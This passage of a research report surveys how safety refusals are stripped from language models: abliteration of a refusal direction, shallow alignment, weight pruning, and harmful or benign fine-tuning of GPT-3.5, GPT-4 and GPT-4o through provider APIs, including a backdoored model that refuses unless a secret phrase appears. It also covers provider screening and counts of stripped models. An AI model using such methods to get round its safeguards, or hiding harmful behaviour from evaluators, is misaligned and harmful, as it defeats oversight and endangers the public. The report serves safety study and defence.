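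Removing refusals barely changed general ability. The altered Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on the MMLU exam, against 79.9% before, and 90.8% on a test of school mathematics, against 91.2%. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Scores on it fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points for the largest model in each family. Arditi and colleagues noted that it includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse. The fall may be a side effect of removing refusals rather than a loss of knowledge.

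Llama 2, the model in the BadLlama experiments, fits the account less well than the other models. Its system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, contained explicit safety guidelines. With this prompt, the abliterated 70B model gave harmful answers to 4.4% of 159 HarmBench requests, compared with 62.9% without it. For Qwen 72B, the figures were 78.0% with its system prompt and 79.2% without. Further tests suggested that the wording of Llama 2's prompt did not fully explain the difference. The results suggest that Llama 2 had some way of refusing that did not depend on r alone, but this offers little protection because anyone who runs their own copy can leave the prompt out.

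Arditi and colleagues described their paper as an existence proof, not a study of the best way to find such a direction. They said that the meaning of r remained unclear and that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. They also found that one jailbreak, a string of characters that made the smallest Qwen model answer harmful requests, strongly suppressed activity along r. Jailbreaks and abliteration may therefore exploit a common weakness, but the evidence came from one string and one model.

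### Safety in the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the 7B chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base models. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama 2-Chat began its answer with a phrase like "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Forcing its base model to begin with a similar phrase cut the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. Text that starts with a refusal usually continues as one, and a base model has already learned this pattern from ordinary writing. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the first few words of its answers.

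To see whether Meta's training had done this, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers written by another model and, at each token, compared the predictions of the chat model and the base model. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(t) log( p(t) / q(t) )

The sum runs over every possible next token t, to which the chat model assigns probability p(t) and the base model assigns q(t). D is zero where the two models assign identical probabilities. D was large for the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much smaller after that, so the chat model predicted the rest of the answer much as the base model did. Qi and colleagues called this shallow safety alignment.

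A little probability theory shows why training can stop there. The chance that a model gives a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

P(h | x) = P(first token | x) × P(the rest | x, first token)

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the model starts to comply, multiplied by the probability that it continues once it has started. If training brings the first probability close to zero, the product is close to zero even if the model would always continue. The usual methods then do nothing to reduce the second probability. People who write example answers do not start to explain a crime and stop halfway. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once these all begin with a refusal, there is hardly ever a harmful one to penalise.

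When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2-Chat 7B gave a harmful completion 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%. Many jailbreaks, including the simple one that Lermen and colleagues compared with fine-tuning, work by getting the model to start its answer by agreeing.

The same paper offers the most direct explanation of why fine-tuning works so fast. Training changes the weights most where the model's predictions are most wrong. When a chat model trains on harmful answers, it is badly wrong about the opening tokens, where it predicts a refusal, and much less wrong about the rest. Nearly all of the early correction therefore goes to the few tokens that determine whether the model refuses. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight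 updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

This also explains why removing refusals takes far fewer examples than adding them. Meta had to train the model to refuse every kind of harmful request without making its ordinary answers worse, while someone removing the refusals only has to restore the way the base model already continued text.

### A small share of the weights

Neither study establishes where in the weights the refusals are. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, investigated this in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2-Chat. They separately estimated how much each weight contributed to refusals and to ordinary answers, then set to zero the weights that mattered for refusals but not for ordinary answers. Zeroing less than 3% of the weights raised the share of harmful requests that the model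 did not refuse from zero to over 90%.

When Wei and colleagues removed the weights most important for refusals without sparing those that ordinary answers also needed, the 7B model became useless. Its average score on six general tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.38, since three of the tests offer two answers per question and three offer four. One would expect this result if a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it, and uses the same weights for understanding as for everything else.

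Wei and colleagues described the loss of ability after the more careful removal as mild, and reported an average score above 0.5. However, a fall from 0.58 to 0.50 would erase more than a third of the model's margin over guessing. A second method preserved more of the model's ability. It removed a few low-rank components of each weight matrix rather than single weights, a change that can be made with a LoRA update. In one case the altered model failed to refuse 71% of harmful requests and still scored 0.58.

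Because refusals depend on so few weights, Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing those weights would protect refusals during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the 7B model on ordinary, harmless instructions, which is enough to weaken refusals. After 100 examples, the unprotected model failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests. The figure was still 94% with 48% of all the model's weights frozen, starting with those most important for safety, and 89% with 67% frozen. Freezing helped noticeably only when the training used ten examples. They suggested that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the existing safety mechanism instead of dismantling it.

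That result limits what the 3% figure can explain. A small, separable mechanism explains well why abliteration and similar edits work, since they cut it out, but it does not explain fine-tuning, which evidently works even when the mechanism stays in place. Fine-tuning is better explained by the concentration of the training signal on the first few tokens.

### One direction or several

Later research has disputed the word "single" in the title of Arditi and colleagues' paper. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, did not subtract averages. They trained a direction directly, rewarding it when erasing it made the model answer harmful requests, when adding it caused refusals, and when erasing it left harmless answers unchanged. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found many directions that met these conditions.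 Some formed a cone, which is the set of all sums

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another and no λ is negative. Every direction in such a cone controlled refusal. They also found directions that were independent in a stricter sense, because erasing one did not change how strongly the model expressed the other. Their trained directions did less damage than the difference of averages, and reduced the loss on TruthfulQA by 40% on average.

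The paper gives little evidence that several refusal mechanisms are harder to remove than one. Erasing any one direction in the cone was enough to make a model answer, so the extra directions do not seem to keep refusals going when one fails. Instead, each seems to provide another way to remove refusals.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model refuses in the same way for different reasons. They computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. They used only 32 requests per category for each calculation, so part of the difference could be noise,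 though they repeated the calculation on fresh requests where they had enough.

Adding any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, at similar rates. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Erasing a direction was more selective. Without the safety direction, the models largely stopped refusing on safety grounds but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were vague, incomplete or beyond their abilities. An abliterated model may therefore still explain that it cannot make a phone call. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly found separate directions for refusing because the model lacks knowledge and refusing because a request is unsafe. Adding either direction influenced the reason the model gave, although the effect on refusals was strong in a Llama model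 and small in a Gemma one.

These findings correct the original account by showing that refusal has more internal structure than one direction can capture. A person can still remove safety refusals without capturing that structure.

Wei and colleagues found signs that recognition of harmful requests is widespread within Llama 2-Chat 7B. The activity of more than half of its 1,024 attention heads, components that carry information between tokens, was enough to tell harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. In 2025, Jiachen Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises their work as showing that a model can still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses its refusal. If so, the training that removes refusals may leave the model's recognition of harm largely intact and cut only the link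 between recognition and refusal.

### Models that reason before answering

All of the models described so far start answering immediately, so whatever leads to a refusal has to happen before the first word. This may be why such small changes work. Newer reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, working through the problem in a passage that can run to many paragraphs.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested four open-weight reasoning models: two small models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Each model wrote five chains of thought for each of 1,946 requests, then five answers from each chain. Answers that followed the same chain agreed with each other much more than answers to the same request in general, so the reasoning influenced whether the model refused.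 For some requests, the first sentence of the chain determined whether the DeepSeek-trained Llama model refused. The model refused consistently when that sentence described someone asking for help with a crime, and complied consistently when it treated the same crime as a puzzle to work out. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about its safety rules, the decision developed more gradually over the chain.

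Erasing a refusal direction made all four reasoning models more compliant, but less reliably than in models that do not reason. It also lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests, typically by 5% to 30% of their original value, compared with changes of around one point in the older models. The researchers concluded that one direction does not separate refusal from general ability as cleanly in reasoning models. Three of the four models had learned by imitating a larger one, and none was a leading commercial system, so the result may not hold generally.

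In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) examined one of the same models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, in more detail. They started with 100 harmful requests that the model always refused and pushed its activations away from refusal under different conditions.

| Pushed away from refusal? | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, held fixed | 39–43% |
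| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written afresh during the push | 94% |
| No | Copied from the run above | 48% |

The original reasoning helped to maintain the refusal, since compliance rose when the researchers removed that reasoning. Reasoning written under the push still produced some compliance after the push had stopped. The paper concludes that reasoning makes a model more robust to changes in its activations alone. This is true when the chain of thought stays fixed, but a person who has altered the weights will normally let the model write new reasoning, and compliance in that case is 94%.

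The study also casts doubt on the older method of counting refusals by searching for stock phrases. In a sample of 50 hand-labelled answers, such a search recognised only 36% of the refusals. BadLlama used this method for its AdvBench scores. It probably worked better on Llama 2, whose refusals were very uniform, but it would make a reasoning model look far more compliant than it is.

Reasoning thus seems to make abliteration less clean and, on the evidence of Yamaguchi and colleagues, more damaging to the model. It is less clear that reasoning protects against fine-tuning, which can change the reasoning and the answer together. Murphy and colleagues had already found DeepSeek-R1's safeguards easy to remove.

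### Whether safety training could go deeper

Most of this evidence supports the view that safety training leaves a model's abilities in place and adds a thin layer of refusal on top. The evidence is strongest for chat models from 2023 and 2024, where studies of activations, output and weights all support this view. But the layer may be thin because of how companies trained these models, not because of a limit on what training can do.

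The shallowness of safety training is at least partly avoidable. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2-Chat 7B on 256 examples in which an answer begins with harmful text and then turns into a refusal. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model then continued harmfully 4.5% of the time instead of 57.0%. Its score for general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples instead. Averaged over three models, its method suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did.

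However, both measurements concern a model whose weights nobody has since changed. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned their deepened model on harmful examples, this still made it give harmful answers, although in several cases fewer than the original would have. A form of fine-tuning that keeps the probabilities of the first few tokens close to their original values worked better. After training on harmful examples, Llama 2-Chat gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with this restriction and 88.9% without it. A company could impose the restriction on customers who fine-tune a model on its servers, but not on people who download the weights and choose their own training method.

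The same difficulty limits defences that rely on the model's remaining ability to recognise harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reported that a model's internal signal of harm grows clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. The signal is easiest to read if one inserts, partway through the answer, the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. A provider could use the signal to stop a harmful answer before it finishes, but someone running their own copy could switch off this filter like any other.

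## Experiments through the fine-tuning interfaces of closed models

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model without giving them its weights. The policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) named OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered this or planned to. Researchers used OpenAI's service to repeat the Llama experiments on its closed models. The results show how much protection a company gets from keeping the weights private when it lets outsiders fine-tune the model.

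### What the customer gets and what the provider keeps

A customer of a fine-tuning interface uploads examples, each consisting of a request and the answer the model should give. The provider trains on them in its own data centre and gives the customer a private address where the new version of the model answers requests. The training looks for a change Δθ to the original weights θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

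Σ −log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here uᵢ is a request, aᵢ is the answer the customer wants, and p is the probability that the altered model gives that answer. The customer chooses the requests and answers, while the provider holds θ and Δθ and decides how to compute the change.

This arrangement gives the provider several chances to intervene that Meta gave up when it published Llama 2. The provider can screen the training examples and add its own, test the new version before the customer may use it, filter requests and answers once it is in use, and withdraw the version or close the account. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) distinguishes trusted monitoring, in which an unmodified model reads the requests and answers, from untrusted monitoring, in which the fine-tuned model does this itself. Untrusted monitoring is riskier because the customer has influenced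 the model's training.

The same paper points out that a provider also has to keep the service useful to honest customers, which rules out some simple defences, such as refusing very small training sets. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50, so an honest customer's training set can be as small as those researchers used to remove refusals.

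### GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2-Chat

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested the open model Llama 2-Chat 7B alongside the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ran the free version of ChatGPT at the time.

They wrote 330 test requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer's harmfulness against the policy from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5, a stricter measure than the phrase search in BadLlama's AdvBench test.

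Training on 10 openly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. OpenAI charged less than $0.20 for this training. With 100 examples, the rate reached 91.8%. Llama 2-Chat's rate rose somewhat less, from 0.3% to 50.0% with 10 examples and 80.0% with 100. The test requests did not overlap with the training examples, so both models had stopped refusing a much wider range of requests than those they were trained on.

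Qi and colleagues' cost of $0.20 was far below BadLlama's $200 mainly because they used so few examples. Customers of a fine-tuning service also don't have to rent a processor or learn to run the training, so in that respect it was easier to remove refusals from a closed model than from an open one.

OpenAI already screened training data in 2023, but its checks did not stop any of these experiments. Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful examples through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. GPT-4, given the same instructions it had as judge, gave all 100 the highest harm score. OpenAI could therefore have caught these examples with a model it already had. Better screening would not have solved the whole problem, because researchers have also removed refusals with training data that passes the filters.

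The researchers then tried a defence that a provider can impose on every customer, which was to add examples of refusals to the training set. These examples add a second group of terms to the sum above, which moves the weights back towards refusing. Adding 50 of them to the 100 harmful examples reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 26.4%. Adding 100 reduced it only to 23.0%, still more than ten times the rate before fine-tuning.

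Testing the finished model can also miss harmful behavior. Qi and colleagues trained another version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a backdoor, so that it would keep refusing harmful requests unless they contained a secret phrase. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the ordinary test requests and 63.3% on the same requests with the phrase added. A provider that tested this version with ordinary requests would probably have approved it. A filter on the model's answers would have had a better chance of catching the harmful ones.

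Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them. They also acknowledged that their scores did not measure how practical or serious the harmful answers were, which would have required experts in each subject.

### Losing refusals by accident

Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on ordinary data weakens refusals. They fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions that developers commonly use to make models more helpful. They trained Llama 2-Chat on LLaVA-Instruct as well, a collection of questions and answers about images.

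| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The same model's rates before fine-tuning differ between datasets because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Wei and colleagues reported a much larger loss of safety for Llama 2-Chat after fine-tuning on harmless data, but they counted every answer that was not a refusal, while Qi and colleagues counted only the most harmful answers.

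Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget some of its earlier training as it learns the new task, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with its training to be harmless. The account of shallow safety training in the previous section suggests a more specific reason. Nearly every response in a dataset of everyday instructions starts by doing what the user asked, so training on them makes compliant openings more likely in general.

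The models' refusals weakened unevenly, with requests about malicious software, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the most affected. Qi and colleagues thought that the companies might have used less safety data on these subjects, or that the difference might come from pre-training. Adding refusal examples helped less with benign training data than with harmful data. After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 31.8% without refusal examples, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000.

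This finding is more relevant to most customers than the deliberate attacks are. Qi and colleagues gave the example of a company that fine-tunes a model for a school tutoring app and assumes the original refusals remain. Nothing in the company's training data would look suspicious, so screening the data would not reveal the problem. Testing the finished model might, because this company has no reason to hide anything. Henderson and colleagues recommended that providers warn customers that refusals may not survive fine-tuning.

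### GPT-4

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) found in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* that GPT-4, though more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo, retained its refusals no better after fine-tuning. They worked with OpenAI as outside testers, when access to GPT-4 fine-tuning was very restricted.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 on 340 examples and tested it on 59 requests that broke OpenAI's terms of service. The original model gave harmful answers to 4 of these (6.8%), and the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 56 (94.9%). The original model's four harmful answers were mild and included tax advice and an article promoting gambling. One of the researchers labelled the answers without knowing which model had written them, and counted an answer as harmful even if it also advised the user against the act.

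The 94.9% probably overstates how completely fine-tuning removed the refusals. The researchers drew the test requests at random from the same pool as the training examples, and most of that pool came from AdvBench, which contains many near-duplicates. They also wrote 16 harder requests on more dangerous subjects. The fine-tuned model answered 10 of these immediately and the other 6 after further prompting that did not work on the original GPT-4.

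Zhan and colleagues estimated that repeating their work would cost less than $245. About $180 of this was for writing and sorting the examples, mostly for people's time. Training came to $63, a guess based on the price of GPT-3.5 because OpenAI had not set a public price for fine-tuning GPT-4. The $245 includes labour, while the $0.20 reported by Qi and colleagues does not, so the two figures are not a fair comparison of how hard the models were to alter.

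GPT-4's general ability fell slightly after fine-tuning. Its score went from 82.0% to 81.3% on the MMLU exam and from 85.1% to 82.1% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. It still scored far higher than GPT-3.5, which got 69.0% and 54.9%. A weaker model had written the example answers used for fine-tuning, so GPT-4 cannot have got its ability from them.

After Zhan and colleagues reported their findings, OpenAI began to filter some harmful requests out of training data. The researchers' own examples still got through when they wrote their paper in November 2023. By December, the filter rejected their whole training set, according to *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI safety nonprofit FAR AI. The filter also rejected FAR AI's own openly harmful sets of 10 and 100 examples, and two sets that had made GPT-3.5 reveal private email addresses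 in earlier research.

Harmless data still passed the filter, and some of it removed refusals. After training on 100 harmless examples, GPT-4's harmfulness rate on AdvBench rose from 0.8% to 71.2%. Training instead on 1,000 everyday instructions raised it only to 1.3%, so the effect depended heavily on which harmless examples the researchers chose. Qi and colleagues had warned that an attacker might look for the harmless data that did the most damage.

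Pelrine and colleagues got these figures with a prompting aid that the original GPT-4 resisted. One version of GPT-4 that they fine-tuned on harmless text gave harmful answers 80.8% of the time with the aid and 3.5% without it. Such a model would look nearly safe in a test that used plain requests. The aid also makes the paper's GPT-3.5 results hard to interpret, because GPT-3.5 already answered 63.7% of the requests harmfully with it before any fine-tuning.

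The paper's abstract states that 15 harmful examples can remove core safeguards from GPT-4. That number comes from a narrower experiment, in which the researchers trained GPT-4 to spread misinformation about one politician, so it is not evidence that 15 examples remove refusals in general.

| Study | Model | Training examples | Harmful answers before and after | What counted as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
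| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 harmful | 1.8%, 88.8% | Top score from GPT-4 |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 7B | 10 harmful | 0.3%, 50.0% | Top score from GPT-4 |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 harmful | 6.8%, 94.9% | A researcher's label, including partly harmful answers |
| Pelrine and colleagues | GPT-4 | 100 harmless | 0.8%, 71.2% | Top score from GPT-4, with a prompting aid |

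### BadGPT-4o

Palisade Research returned to the subject in December 2024 with *BadGPT-4o*. Ekaterina Krupkina and Dmitrii Volkov applied a version of Qi and colleagues' method to GPT-4o, a closed model that OpenAI had released that year. They tested the altered model on HarmBench and on StrongREJECT, which also scores how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. It did as well on both benchmarks as the best jailbreaks designed with full access to a model's weights.

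Krupkina and Volkov reported no loss of general ability, either on a shortened version of MMLU or in open-ended answers. Many jailbreaks make the prompt longer or the answers worse, and fine-tuning avoided both problems. The MMLU result is good evidence against serious damage, but the shortened exam has only 100 questions, so a drop of a couple of points could easily go unnoticed. The result is therefore weak evidence against small losses like those Zhan and colleagues found in GPT-4.

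This result matters most because of its date. OpenAI had known about the problem since Qi and colleagues reported it in 2023, and had then blocked some harmful training sets. Krupkina and Volkov wrote that the method had been public for a year and was still easy to use. A provider's ability to fix a weakness does little good if the provider leaves it open for that long.

### What providers now check

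According to its current guide, OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model before the customer may use it. The test covers 13 categories, including hate, violence, self-harm and "illicit", which means advice on how to commit illegal acts. Each category has a threshold for failed answers, and OpenAI blocks the model if it exceeds any of them.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, checks both the training data and the fine-tuned model. According to *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, its guide for customers who fine-tune GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Microsoft's software first looks for harmful content in the training data and stops the job if it finds too much. After training, the software tests the new model in a simulated conversation and blocks the model if it gives harmful answers too often. Customers can't change the thresholds.

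Microsoft's categories are violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. They do not include malicious software or fraud, two of the subjects where Qi and colleagues found that harmless training weakened refusals most. A model that had become more willing to help with a scam might pass, unless Microsoft catches it another way. OpenAI's "illicit" category covers more of these subjects.

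When a customer's model fails evaluation, both companies tell the customer which categories it failed. This helps an honest developer whose model lost its refusals by accident, but it equally helps a dishonest one. Henderson and colleagues had also warned that customers would lose some privacy through inspection, because the company has to read their data. Microsoft tries to limit this by running its evaluations in a private workspace for each customer and keeping only the final result.

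OpenAI's screening appears to have become stricter. In August 2025, a customer asked on OpenAI's community forum why OpenAI had rejected a training file that had passed the public moderation tool. Others reported an "unsafe training file" and a model that failed for unsafe outputs in October. A few complaints cannot show how often this happens or whether the rejections were right, but they suggest that OpenAI no longer relied only on the kind of tool that had missed most of the harmful examples in 2023.

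### Who can still fine-tune in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. On 7 May 2026 it barred organisations that had never fine-tuned a model from starting, and on 2 July it barred those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days from new training. The remaining customers can start new training until 6 January 2027, and their existing models will run until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure. The reasons may have been commercial, so the closure should not count as a safety measure, although it will have the effect of one.

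OpenAI never extended the service to its newest general models. Its *Model optimization* guide lists the GPT-4.1 family, GPT-4o and the small reasoning model o4-mini as open to fine-tuning, but no model from the GPT-5 series, even though it recommends GPT-5.6 for new work. OpenAI plans to shut down o4-mini and the smallest GPT-4.1 model on 23 October 2026, along with customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

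Microsoft has its own timetable for fine-tuning. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila wrote that existing customers could keep training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini until at least the end of September 2026. Fine-tuned versions of both can run until 31 March 2027. Customers can train GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini until the original models retire, and can use the fine-tuned versions for a year after that.

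In May 2026 Microsoft also announced reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5, in which the customer supplies a way to grade the model's answers instead of writing example answers. Microsoft described the service as "gated", which apparently means that the company decides which customers may use it. Checking customers in advance is a stronger control than checking their data, if the company does it carefully.

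Google has moved fine-tuning to its business platform. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, updated in August 2025, said that the company's main developer interface had offered no model for fine-tuning since May, but that Google planned to bring the feature back. Google Cloud continued to offer fine-tuning, and its documentation lists Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. A newer Google tutorial, *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, uses Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google describes as a lightweight model.

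Fine-tuning of closed models is still available in October 2026, mostly to established business customers and for older or smaller models. The GPT-5 service is an exception, and Microsoft limits access to it. New customers can no longer sign up to repeat the experiment of Qi and colleagues on OpenAI's own service.

### How well the defences work

The experiments of 2023 are a poor guide to current services because of the new checks. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) likewise argues that studies of open models and older closed ones reveal little about commercial models behind moderation systems. However, it found that the closed models it tested were still fundamentally vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning.

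A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), reaches a similar but more qualified conclusion. Layered defences can detect the openly harmful data used in the earliest attacks. Some later attacks got past all the layers in tests on GPT-4, but they were more expensive to carry out and limited what the model could express. According to the survey, providers will probably recognise at least some of these attacks quickly as their defences improve. The defences have therefore made misuse harder but not impossible.

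Better defences also seem available. *MetaDefense* (2025) combines extra safety training with checks before and during each answer. Its developers tested it on GPT-3.5 Turbo by training the model first with their defence and then on partly harmful data. The defence substantially reduced harmful answers and kept the model's accuracy on an ordinary task. The test covered one old model. The developers ran most of their tests on open models because, they noted, experiments on closed models are expensive and access is limited.

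Outsiders can rerun a test on Llama 2 whenever they like, but a result on a closed service holds only until the provider changes a filter or withdraws the model. The providers know more, but OpenAI and Microsoft do not report in their guides how many training sets they reject, how many finished models fail the checks, or how often someone gets past them. An outsider can see that the checks exist and that researchers have sometimes got past them, but not how much misuse they prevent.

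### How far this weakens the case for closed models

Henderson and colleagues concluded in January 2024 that closed models with a fine-tuning service carried risks similar to those of open models. They wrote that removing the refusals was "just as easy and affordable" for closed models as for open ones. Their results support this, since ten examples and $0.20 were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and customers did not need their own processor. In 2023 the closed models were also more capable than the open ones, so a version of GPT-4 without refusals was arguably more worrying than BadLlama.

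The comparison is weaker once the safety fine-tuning has been removed. Someone who strips Llama 2 has a private copy that Meta can neither monitor nor recall, while a stripped GPT-4 stays on OpenAI's servers, tied to an account, and OpenAI can monitor every harmful request. If OpenAI notices the misuse, it can end it at once. It can also block the same training data for everyone else, as it apparently did with Zhan and colleagues' examples. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes how an attacker with open weights can simply train for longer, and how nothing enforces the developer's protection after release.

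This advantage depends on the provider noticing. Qi and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues told OpenAI what they had done, so their experiments do not show whether the company would have found out by itself. A provider also cannot take back an answer it has already delivered, so if the danger is a single set of instructions for a weapon, closing the account a week later may be too late. Cutting someone off is much more valuable against misuse that takes many requests over a long period, such as running a fraud.

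The results therefore seriously weaken one argument for closed models, that customers cannot remove the refusals without access to the weights, since customers could do so for at least the first year of these fine-tuning services. They weaken much less the argument that a provider should be able to correct its mistakes. OpenAI can shut down every fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whenever it chooses, while Meta cannot do this for BadLlama or any other altered copy of Llama 2. A company that judges fine-tuning too risky can also keep selling access to its model without it, as OpenAI has done so far with its GPT-5 models on its own platform.

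## Stripped models in circulation

Gade and colleagues correctly predicted that developers would keep publishing unrestricted versions of language models as more capable ones came out. By October 2026, people had published thousands of stripped models, including versions of strong open-weight models that were only weeks old. Researchers know much less about who uses these models and for what.

### The uncensored models of 2023

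People were sharing models without refusals well before BadLlama. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) traced them back to March 2022 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The earliest included base models such as GPT-J, which nobody had trained to refuse. The number of new models began to climb in April 2023, when 42 appeared, and reached 872 a month by March 2025. Some developers made them by fine-tuning on conversations with every refusal deleted, and others by training on openly harmful text.

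Criminals used some of these models. *Malla* (2024), an earlier study by three of the same researchers, examined 212 malicious services and identified eight models behind them, including an uncensored version of Llama 2. That model was worse at writing malicious code and phishing emails than two OpenAI models that other services used. So a criminal in 2023 could have good reason to prefer a capable closed model to an unrestricted open one. The closed models' advantage shrinks as stripped models become more capable.

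### Counting models and downloads

Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report on WXXI News. These are counts of entries, and one model can have many entries because people upload compressed copies that fit on a home computer.

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) counted original stripped models separately from copies. They searched Hugging Face by keyword and had GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. They found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies for the period from January 2024 to early March 2026. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so both numbers are approximate.

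The same researchers found that a free tool for automating abliteration, released in late 2025, had sped up production. Developers published about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month afterwards. In early 2026 the tool accounted for 54% of new originals.

The tool's author, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times in May 2026 that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models and had downloaded them 13 million times (reprinted in the Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). Nobody has audited these figures, but Garcia and colleagues' data allow a rough check on the first. Their monthly rate implies about 1,500 separately stripped models between the tool's release and early March. If the tool produced 54% of those, it made about 800. Weidmann's total therefore probably includes compressed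 copies, though very fast growth in the spring could also explain it.

The download figure works out at about 3,700 per model, but downloads are usually very uneven. In the earlier count by Lin and colleagues, ten of 11,598 models accounted for nearly half of all downloads. The most popular, with 20 million, was Mistral 7B, a base model that many people presumably downloaded for ordinary work. The number of downloads also differs from the number of users, since one person can try a dozen models and an automated system can fetch the same one repeatedly.

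The largest count comes from Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works against terrorist activity online. In late September 2026, it found more than 29,000 entries on Hugging Face that advertised a model as uncensored or without safeguards, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Some models advertised this way may still refuse harmful requests. Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026), for example, announced versions of two Chinese models that would answer fully on topics the originals restricted, but the company said it had kept their refusals of harmful requests.

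| Source | Period or date | What was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | To July 2025 | Models without effective refusals, including base models and compressed copies | 11,598 |
| Garcia and colleagues | January 2024 to March 2026 | Original stripped models | 3,471 |
| Garcia and colleagues | January 2024 to March 2026 | Compressed copies | 8,164 |
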